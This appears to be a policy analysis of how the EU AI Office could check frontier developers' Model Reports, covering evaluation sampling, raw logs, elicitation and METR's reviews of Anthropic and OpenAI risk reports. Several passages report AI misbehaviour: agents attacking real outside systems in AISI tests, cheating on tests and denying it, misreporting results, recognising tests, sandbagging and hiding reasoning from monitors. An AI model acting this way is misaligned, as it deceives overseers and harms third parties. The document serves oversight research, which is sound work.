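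The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' broader practices as well as their reports. Seven experts graded nine companies, mostly on public documents. In risk assessment, which includes how openly a company discloses its elicitation methods, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while the other four, including Mistral, failed. Both xAI and Mistral have signed the Code's safety chapter. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, xAI was among the companies with about 80% complete documentation. The two assessments used different evidence and criteria, but the contrast suggests that a company can complete most of its documentation and still get a low grade from experts for risk assessment.

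All these scores are for public documents. Reed and colleagues suspect that developers leave out some details because they could help attackers or have commercial value. Neither is a valid reason to withhold them from the AI Office, so the confidential reports may well be more complete.

### Comparing the report with outside evidence

Outside evidence can change what a score seems to mean. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests.

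OpenAI's report on o3 gave o3 and the older o1 the same score on a virology test, 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version of the test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran its harder recommended version, in which a model has to select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had probably hidden the improvement.

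The AI Office could make similar comparisons in the cyber example. If an outside tester got a 30% success rate from the same model on similar tasks, the provider would have to explain why it reported 12%. But companies often write their own tests and keep them private, so there may be no outside result to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) organises public evaluation results and covers only what it can derive from the published record.

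Outside scores also depend on choices made by the people who produce them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public tool for scoring models in light of the Code. Users can average a model's results over all test conditions or count only its worst result on each item. They can also combine the safety score s with a measure of the model's general capability c, using the formula s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where w is the weight given to capability. A model with s = 80 and c = 70 scores 80 if w is 0, about 49 if w is 0.5 and 30 if w is 1. The right score depends on what the user wants to know.

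Incidents can provide evidence that no benchmark does, especially about safeguards. Under the Code, signatories must send the AI Office an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They must later explain the causes, including any failure of the safeguards. One such case could refute a claim that the filters stop this kind of attack. A newly released model has no incident record, and even for older models a clean record proves much less, because attackers rarely disclose which model they used and the provider may never find out.

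The AI Office has one advantage over other readers because it receives reports from all signatories with such models. If two companies use the same cyber test and one gets far better results from a similar model, the AI Office can ask the other why. The public can make that comparison only if both companies publish their results.

### What rests on the provider's word

Anyone who works only from documents eventually has to trust the people who wrote them. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. McCaslin and colleagues point to cases in other industries, such as Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars. Someone reading the resulting figures carefully might have caught a careless mistake, but would have been unlikely to catch deliberate fraud.

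A provider can mislead readers by leaving out results. It must report all "relevant" evaluation results, but it makes the first judgement about which are relevant. A reader may notice that a report contains no chemical tests at all, but would probably not notice that the provider had left out one of the cyber tests it had run. The provider could make such omissions harder to hide by giving an independent body a list of its planned tests in advance. STREAM gives credit for the related step of registering beforehand which results would change the conclusion.

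A reader can't tell from a low test score whether a model lacks an ability or has only been trained not to show it. Developers sometimes try to train dangerous knowledge out of a model, and the model may then do badly on a test even though a skilled attacker could still recover that knowledge.

Claims about safeguards are hard to test for another reason. The provider can describe how its own testers tried to get past its filters, but evidence of how the filters perform against millions of real users is mostly in the provider's logs, if it exists at all.

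The claim about elicitation matters most in the cyber example. If better prompts, better tools or more computing time raised the model's success rate by a factor of 1.7, it would go from 12% to 20.4% and cross the limit. If the true rate in the provider's setup were 16.5%, the top of the confidence interval, a factor of just over 1.2 would be enough. The interval doesn't account for such improvements because it covers only chance variation within one setup. The report alone could not rule out that a better setup would raise the rate this much.

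Stein-Perlman collected some cases in which the difference was larger:

- On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR had obtained 0.51 from the same model, about 2.4 times as much.
- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. After it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, the result was about 0.72, or 4.8 times as high.
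- On one set of cyber tests, other researchers raised the success rate of Meta's model from 5% to 100%.

He calls these examples "cherry-picked", and Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The examples make a factor of 1.7 hard to dismiss, but they don't show that it is typical. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous cyber abilities, so the company's conclusion was right even though its tests did not support it.

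A provider can make its claim about elicitation more believable by showing how the score changes as the testers try harder. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a model that scores 47% in the standard setup, 53% with better supporting software and 64% with more computing time and the best of five attempts. The score was still rising when the testers stopped, so 64% is probably not the model's ceiling. If the last few rounds of effort had added nothing, a reader would have more reason to believe that the testers were close to the ceiling. Listing techniques isn't enough. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one framework got only half marks on elicitation because it named prompting, fine-tuning and tool use without relating them to the effort an attacker might make.

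Those figures would still come from the provider. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies share full transcripts of their internal evaluations with outside evaluators, who could then verify the results and spot misleading ones.

### How a report can pass and still be wrong

A report's conclusion could be false even if the provider has been honest, the arithmetic is correct and every required part is there. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their own standard even if the underlying evaluations are "highly flawed".

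The tasks might be the wrong ones. Suppose half of the 200 runs involved puzzles about websites and half involved breaking into company networks. The model succeeded 4 times on the puzzles and 20 times on the networks. The total is still 24, but the success rate on the network tasks, which are closest to an attack on a hospital, is 20%, at the limit. A reader could spot this if the provider broke down the results by type of task, but not if it had tested the model only on puzzles.

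The provider might also have overlooked a scenario. For example, it may have thought carefully about a criminal gang overseas but never about a hospital employee who already has a password. An experienced security expert might notice the omission, but a reviewer relying on a checklist based on the Code probably wouldn't, because signatories choose their own scenarios.

The limit might also be too high. If attackers could cause serious harm with a model that succeeds only 5% of the time, 12% is unacceptable, however precisely the provider measured it. Readers can dispute limits, and Stein-Perlman called the thresholds for two of Anthropic's biology tests "absurd", but they can't settle such a dispute by reading the report alone.

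### What reading still achieves

Even when the AI Office cannot test a premise, it can ask the provider to state it more precisely. "We used extensive elicitation" is almost impossible to disprove, but the company's records could disprove "Two engineers worked on this for six weeks, and the last two weeks did not improve the score." The AI Office could also ask who chose the tasks, why refusals counted as failures and which other limits the company considered. If the provider has no good answers, it might discover a weakness in its own argument.

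Written premises also make it harder for a provider to change its story. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after a model's release. If the provider wrote that its justification would fail if public tools raised the model's success rate above 15%, and independent researchers reached 25% with free software four months later, it would have to update its report. It might also face a penalty if it had misled the AI Office. Without the written condition, the provider could reply that it had expected the improvement and that its safety margin already allowed for it.

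## What would raw evaluation data add?

Even a precise description of tests in a provider's report can be wrong. To check it, the AI Office would need the raw evaluation data: the tasks, prompts, full model outputs, scores, settings and logs behind the reported results. In the invented cyber example, that means the record of all 200 runs, including every command the model entered and the reason each run counted as a success or a failure.

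### What signatories must provide and keep

Under Measure 7.3, signatories must already give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, which is a small part of the raw data. The samples can be answers to questions or step-by-step records of what a model did during a longer task, called trajectories. Signatories must also include any trajectory that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it was not randomly selected.

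If the AI Office asks, the signatory must provide a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples, but the Code gives no figure. For a test with 200 runs, the AI Office could argue that it needs nearly all of them, and a signatory would have trouble explaining why 20 were enough.

The Code also doesn't specify whether a sample must include the model's chain of thought. It mentions chains of thought explicitly when it describes what evaluators should have access to, but not when it describes samples. A signatory might therefore send only the model's actions and final answers.

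The rules on record-keeping are weaker. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep descriptions of their evaluations for ten years, including "results and strategies", but it does not mention full logs. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods, though they may wait to compile this until the AI Office asks. A signatory that deleted its logs a year after release might still comply with Measure 10.1, even though it could no longer supply further samples. The Code doesn't state how long signatories must be able to supply them.

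The Code's requirement that evaluations be reproducible gives the AI Office a better argument for requesting raw evaluation data. The glossary lists several ways to show reproducibility. One is to release "adequate amounts" of evaluation data and code securely to the AI Office, along with details of the test environment and the elicitation. But a signatory can choose another way, such as having an independent party reproduce the results.

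The signatory might not have the data from external evaluators' tests, because it is not allowed to store or analyse the inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. The AI Office might therefore have to ask the evaluator for the data.

### How much five samples reveal

Suppose a model does something worrying in a fraction p of its outputs. The chance that n random outputs include at least one such output is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

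| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 5 samples | Chance of seeing it in 50 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 outputs | 97% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | over 99% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 39% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 2,995 |

Five samples are enough to learn what the tasks look like and to notice a fault that affects half the runs, but they are unlikely to include a rare behaviour. A behaviour that appears in none of the five could still occur in up to 45% of outputs (at 95% confidence).

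For example, in July 2026 the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one cyber challenge across several models. In 10 of them, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). A random sample of five runs would have had about a 65% chance of including none of those 10.

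Most of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they made up 9 of the model's 43 runs, so a random sample of five would have had a 71% chance of including at least one. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and a score for that task would not have shown that the model had also attacked outsiders.

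The formula holds only if the reader recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. For a behaviour that occurs in 10% of samples, a reader who spots only half the instances has a 23% chance of finding it in five samples, rather than 41%.

### If the provider draws the sample

The formula also assumes that the samples are drawn honestly and at random, but under the Code the signatory draws them. A provider that disliked its first five samples could discard them and draw again. If the behaviour occurs in 10% of outputs, 59% of five-sample draws contain no instance of it, so the provider would need fewer than two draws on average to get a set without it. The AI Office could not tell from the samples that the provider had redrawn them.

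An honest provider can also skew the sample by accident. It might leave out runs that crashed, or draw only from the last round of testing, so that the samples are random but come from an incomplete list of runs.

Before the AI Office chooses which logs to inspect, the provider could, with little effort, send it a numbered list of all its runs with a hash of each log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The provider could then no longer swap or alter a log without detection, and the list would reveal almost nothing sensitive. A dishonest provider could still omit runs, although its records of computing use might not match the list. The Code doesn't require this procedure, but nothing in it prevents the AI Office from proposing it.

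### What the full data would allow

With the full data, the AI Office could recompute the results under different assumptions. Suppose the 200 runs in the cyber example were ten attempts at each of 20 tasks. The 24 successes, reported as 12%, could come from two tasks that the model solved every time and four that it solved once. An attacker with ten tries would then succeed on 6 of the 20 tasks, or 30%. The same 12% could also come from 16 tasks that the model solved once and four that it solved twice, in which case the attacker would succeed on all 20.

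Google DeepMind's recalculated test of AI research ability shows how much this choice can matter. An outside reader with the results of each attempt could probably have made the same calculation.

The AI Office could also look for broken tasks. A task may be impossible because a server was down or because the scoring program rejected correct answers. If eight of the 20 tasks were broken, the model had 24 successes in 120 valid runs, or 20%, which is exactly the provider's limit.

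Refusals are another reason why a model may score too low. The 12 outright refusals in the example are easy to count in the logs. A reader might also find runs in which the model accepted the task but later stopped trying without saying so. The Code requires signatories to fund the inspection of results for software bugs and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". The AI Office could therefore ask what that inspection found. If it found nothing in hundreds of difficult runs, the AI Office should probably ask how thorough it was.

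Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests, it found some by each of the five models it examined. Most of the models did not admit to it when questioned. If the model in the example had found the answer in a leftover file in six of its 24 successes, its rate on the intended task would be 9%. The AI Office shouldn't simply subtract such runs, though, because hackers also find unintended ways in, and a cheating model raises questions about loss of control.

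The logs should also contain the elicitation settings: which version of the model the testers used, which tools it had and how long it could work. If 60 of the 176 failed runs stopped because the model reached a step limit, the provider could hardly claim that 12% was the best the model could do. Dated scores would also let the AI Office check a provider's claim that the last two weeks of elicitation brought no improvement.

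Reading the outputs can change a conclusion in ways that recalculating scores can't. A researcher writing as peralice (2026) ran a benchmark for cheating on Claude Fable 5.2 and reported the results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The model cheated in roughly 10% of runs on average, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. After skimming the runs marked as cheating, peralice suspected bugs in the automatic graders, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had materially misreported numbers in its own code. If peralice had thrown out those runs after skimming them, the corrected score would have been less accurate than the original. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the AI Office could easily make the same mistake when it rescores a provider's results.

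### What the data cannot settle

Raw data covers only the tests that someone ran. If the provider never tested the model as an assistant to a human hacker, 200 complete logs of the model working alone contain no evidence about that scenario. The logs also don't show whether a 20% success rate is an acceptable limit.

There can also be too much data to read. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of its Mythos Preview model, describes a single automated audit with 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. At ten minutes per session, one person would need almost ten working weeks to read them all. The AI Office could have another AI model do most of the reading. It would then have to compare that model's judgements with those of human readers on a random subset of sessions, including some in which the model found nothing wrong.

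People who have studied the same incident may disagree about why a model behaved as it did. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested in the experiments that followed the July incident. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had detected the test. A regulator would want to know which, because only the first explanation gives much reason to expect the same good behaviour in ordinary use.

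### When the model knows it is in a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, has become common in the most capable models. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The same report says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within months from almost nothing to near the level of American models.

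A model's awareness of a test may not change its behaviour. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to the effect on behaviour. It uses signals inside the model to score each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. That is a serious omission for anyone relying on the audit, because readers cannot correct for a bias if they don't know its direction.

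The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse when they know they are being tested. In one environment that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Regulators worry about results like Fable 5.2's, where a model behaves better when it knows that someone is watching.

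Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, got a different result at OpenAI when they compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

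The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured, and that hint may have mattered more than the statement that it was a benchmark. Either way, the AI Office cannot assume that a model always looks safer when it is aware of being tested.

A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes the logs less informative. A reader can find this awareness in a transcript only if the model writes it down, and 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told that a monitor was watching. Anthropic's measure relies on access to the model's internal workings, which ordinary logs do not contain. The number of transcripts that mention a test is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full count. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind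 AISI's December post, that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly weaken an acceptance justification. Suppose a provider argues that its model did nothing harmful in 1,000 test runs. If the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, the true rate of harmful behaviour is probably below 0.3% (at 95% confidence). But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and always behaves well when it suspects one, only the other 40 runs count as evidence, and the true rate could be as high as 7%. This is close to a worst case, since many models presumably behave normally even when they suspect a test. The provider would still have to show that its own model does, and more runs of the same kind would not show this.

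In AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that awareness of being tested had changed the models' behaviour.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative. When AISI recreated the July incident in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) therefore recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed the situation was simulated. The AI Office should be wary of a Model Report that dismisses a bad result on the grounds that the model knew it was being tested.

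In tests of ability, the main worry is that a model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. In the cyber example, the true success rate could then be above 12% even if the provider scored every attempt correctly. Under the Code, such underperformance is a form of deception that signatories must guard against.

That gives the AI Office good grounds to ask providers to measure the effect, since a sentence in the report saying that the provider "considered" evaluation awareness would be a poor substitute. A provider could run the same tasks with and without clues that they are a test, or compare its tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. AISI has also published methods for studying whether models can tell tests from real use, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) applied them to four models.

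### Samples, full logs or a new test

The AI Office could check a result by reading samples, reanalysing the full logs or rerunning the tests on the model. In the cyber example, these three methods would achieve quite different things.

| | Reading samples | Reanalysing full logs | Rerunning the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI Office needs | Five samples per test, or more on request | All outputs, scores and settings, and the time or software to go through them | The model, the tasks, computing power and a secure test environment |
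| What it could find | Unrealistic tasks, or a fault that affects many runs | Miscounts, refusals, broken tasks, cheating and runs that stopped too early | A higher success rate with better tools or more time |
| What it could still miss | Rare behaviour, and anything the provider kept out of the draw | Abilities that nobody drew out, and tests that nobody ran | Behaviour that appears only in real use, and whether 20% is the right limit |

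Moving from samples to full logs probably brings the most benefit for the least money. A provider that has kept its files only has to transfer them securely, and the AI Office can then check several premises of the argument that it previously had to accept. But reanalysing the logs cannot show what the model would have done with better tools. Someone would have to run the model again to find out, and the AI Office would need to use its legal powers to get access to it.

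Repeating the provider's test could expose a badly wrong result but not a slightly flattering one. If the AI Office repeated all 200 runs in the same way, chance alone would produce a somewhat different number of successes. The Office would need to see about 39 successes (19.5%), compared with the provider's 24 (12%), before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. The model might also recognise the new test as easily as the old one.

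Dangerous tests are difficult to run safely, even for experienced organisations. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) on 1 October, about two months after the incident, that it could resume most of its evaluation activity.

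The AI Office could save effort by using the logs to decide what to rerun. In the example, it might repeat only the 60 runs that reached the step limit and allow the model more steps. If 16 of them then succeeded, the total would rise from 24 to 40 out of 200, which is the provider's own limit of 20%.

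## What have outside reviewers been able to check in similar reports?

The public cannot see how a real Model Report would do under checks like these. The nearest evidence comes from reviews of risk reports that developers chose to share with outsiders, mainly METR. METR's *Updates* (2026), a dated list of its publications, includes six such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. Five cover reports by Anthropic, and one covers OpenAI's method for testing its gpt-oss models.

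Anthropic did not write its reports for a regulator. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of them, describes itself as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy. The parts METR reviewed cover two dangers, a model that works against the people in charge of it and a model that automates research. The Code would mostly class both as loss of control, but a Model Report must also cover weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

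Anthropic's reports also have a clearer structure than the Code requires. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* presents its case on misalignment (a model having goals its developers did not intend) as eight numbered claims, two of which have four numbered sub-claims each. It lists the limitations in a separate part.

The reviewers had no legal powers and saw only what the developer agreed to share, but they test models professionally and could question the company's researchers directly. A developer that invites reviewers is probably more confident in its report than one that doesn't, so these reports may be better than the average one the AI Office receives.

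### Checking the tests but not the threshold

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the model as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become in biology, chemistry and hacking. OpenAI reported that its internal safety advisory group reviewed this work and concluded that even the retrained model fell short of "High" capability, the level at which the company requires stronger safeguards.

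METR (2025) reviewed the method. The reviewers read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from the same kind of experiment on an older model, o4-mini. They also met the researchers. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that would improve the tests, concerned catastrophic risk, and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. It did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise, or what an attacker could do with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

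METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight, perhaps because METR considered one recommendation only partly addressed. Several of the changes were central to the experiment. OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, a biology test whose earlier version had overstated performance, and added similar material to the hostile training. It also published results that help distinguish refusals from a lack of ability. A reviewer who starts after testing has ended can only request such changes for future tests.

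ProtocolQA was the one biology test on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so this result alone might decide whether a model counted as "High". METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria. OpenAI first replied that it used a "holistic process", and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

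Stein-Perlman had found much the same gap in the o3 report using only public documents. In this case, the gap remained even with a nondisclosure agreement and meetings with the researchers. The AI Office should have less trouble with this, because signatories must define measurable tiers in the Framework they send it.

OpenAI also asked METR to delete a passage comparing the published paper with the earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR deleted it and disclosed that it had done so. Such a comparison can show whether a company changed its reasoning after seeing the results, so readers lost useful information even though METR kept all its conclusions.

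### What a good question can bring out

In its 2025 report, Anthropic assessed the risk of "sabotage", meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a later catastrophe, such as hiding a weakness in code or poisoning its successors' training data. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, samples from its alignment tests (tests for unwanted goals and behaviour), and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. The reviewers sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions they expected the report's argument to depend on. For example, they asked it to confirm that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability,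 and that training had not penalised the model for writing about bad intentions in its chain of thought.

That last assumption mattered because Anthropic's case relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. If training had punished the model for revealing bad intentions, a chain of thought that showed none would be much less reassuring. Anthropic first said that the pressure from training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic apparently had not known this before, so reviewers could not have learned it from the original report, however carefully they read it.

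Other answers were harder to check:

- Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) from one model to the next. The estimate helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability, but the reviewers could not directly verify it.
- The reviewers wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, in order to catch misrepresentations. Anthropic called for volunteers. By the time of publication METR had interviewed one employee, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies.
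- Anthropic stated that it had received no whistleblower reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. METR reported no independent check of this.

A single interview is weak evidence, but the idea is good because it costs little and a company that gives false answers would worry that its staff might contradict them.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might "instinctually" pursue bad goals and recognise tests, without putting either into words. Monitors that read the chain of thought would then miss both. Anthropic fixed many other problems before the final version of the review, which listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. An earlier version had listed 6 and 17.

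### When the reviewers bring their own evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company again shared the unredacted text and an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. The reviewers sent their first draft after two weeks. They agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major objections to the argument: the alignment tests might have missed bad behaviour because the model recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had very little evidence that the model's abilities were too limited for sabotage.

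Some of METR's reasons for doubt came from its own work. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the setup and detection method differed. But if Opus 4.6 did things that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, there might be others. METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

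METR accepted the conclusion anyway, and said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

This was reasonable at the time, but the record of incidents was less complete than anyone knew. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. One case, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, months after the review. It happened during testing, so it does not contradict what METR had observed about public use, and one more incident might not have changed the verdict. Still, the strength of "no known incidents" as evidence depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for them.

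Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the other three cases. Gathering material to share with METR helped it notice that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth case was in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other cases as serious. A stricter reviewer might want people or another company's model to check Claude's judgements about Claude.

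Anthropic privately told METR that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them. Staff had then done a basic check of those by hand. Anthropic also admitted that a test of whether the model could carry out secret side tasks had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower than the reported one. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments.

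METR dropped three further objections after receiving private explanations. It could not share at least one of these explanations with readers, so they have to trust its judgement.

Anthropic revised its report in early March, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues from a second version of its review. METR (2026) still recommends the first version, which assesses the report as Anthropic originally sent it. The AI Office has a similar reason to keep every version of a Model Report, since mistakes in a first draft are evidence of how carefully the company works.

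### How one survey looked from closer up

In a separate Risk Report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Most of its tests for this had become too easy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to Anthropic, none believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools.

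METR first compared Anthropic's claim with the company's public system card. According to the card, five of the 16 respondents had originally given a more worrying answer. Three thought the model would probably reach this level within three months, and two thought it already had. They gave less worrying answers only after Anthropic contacted them.

Anthropic then gave the reviewers the questionnaire. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have ticked the same box, so the survey would have looked unanimous even if all 16 had believed there was a 40% chance. Anthropic also told employees in the questionnaire that it would use the results to rule a higher risk level in or out, and asked about abilities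 "that we don't expect to see".

Finally, the reviewers asked about the follow-up conversations. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The missing answer changes the result only slightly, from 16 out of 16 to 15 out of 15 with one unknown. The follow-up procedure is more troubling. Anthropic contacted only the employees who had given worrying answers, so the procedure could lower the number of such answers but not raise it. Anthropic would not have contacted an employee who misread the question and wrongly chose "unlikely". METR had no reason to expect that the conversations had put strong pressure on people in this case, but it saw only summaries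 of them.

The reviewers found another weakness just by thinking through the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research. But progress could speed up enormously without it if AI systems did all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction. In the terms of the cyber example, this is an overlooked scenario.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. It based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which no credible reports emerged of the model automating a field. A reviewer without this evidence would have had to ask for a lot more information or leave the question open.

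### More access, and less of it in public

METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report, with very different access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for a review of the section on automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under the Code, a disagreement about whether a model has crossed a threshold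 could matter even when everyone accepts that the risk is low, because a signatory's safeguards depend on which tier its model has reached.

On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its own study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

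Access to the redacted evidence did not remove the uncertainty, because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The AI Office should expect similar uncertainty with some Model Reports, even if a signatory provides everything the Office asks for.

The terms of publication have varied:

| METR's review | What the developer could do | What it removed or changed |
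|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, October 2025 | Withhold approval of the text | A comparison between a draft and the published paper |
| First sabotage report, October 2025 | Review the text before publication | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redact passages or veto the review | A detail about changes in training, which METR reworded |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Redact passages or veto the review | Nothing |
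| Misalignment, October 2026 | Redact passages or veto the review | No redactions; minor wording changes after feedback |
| Study of research acceleration, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic does not seem to have used its veto on these reviews, but the public might not learn of a review that a company had blocked. METR wants future agreements to exclude a veto. The company also largely decides whether to have a review at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. He thought it should at least request one next time.

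### Going beyond the developer's document

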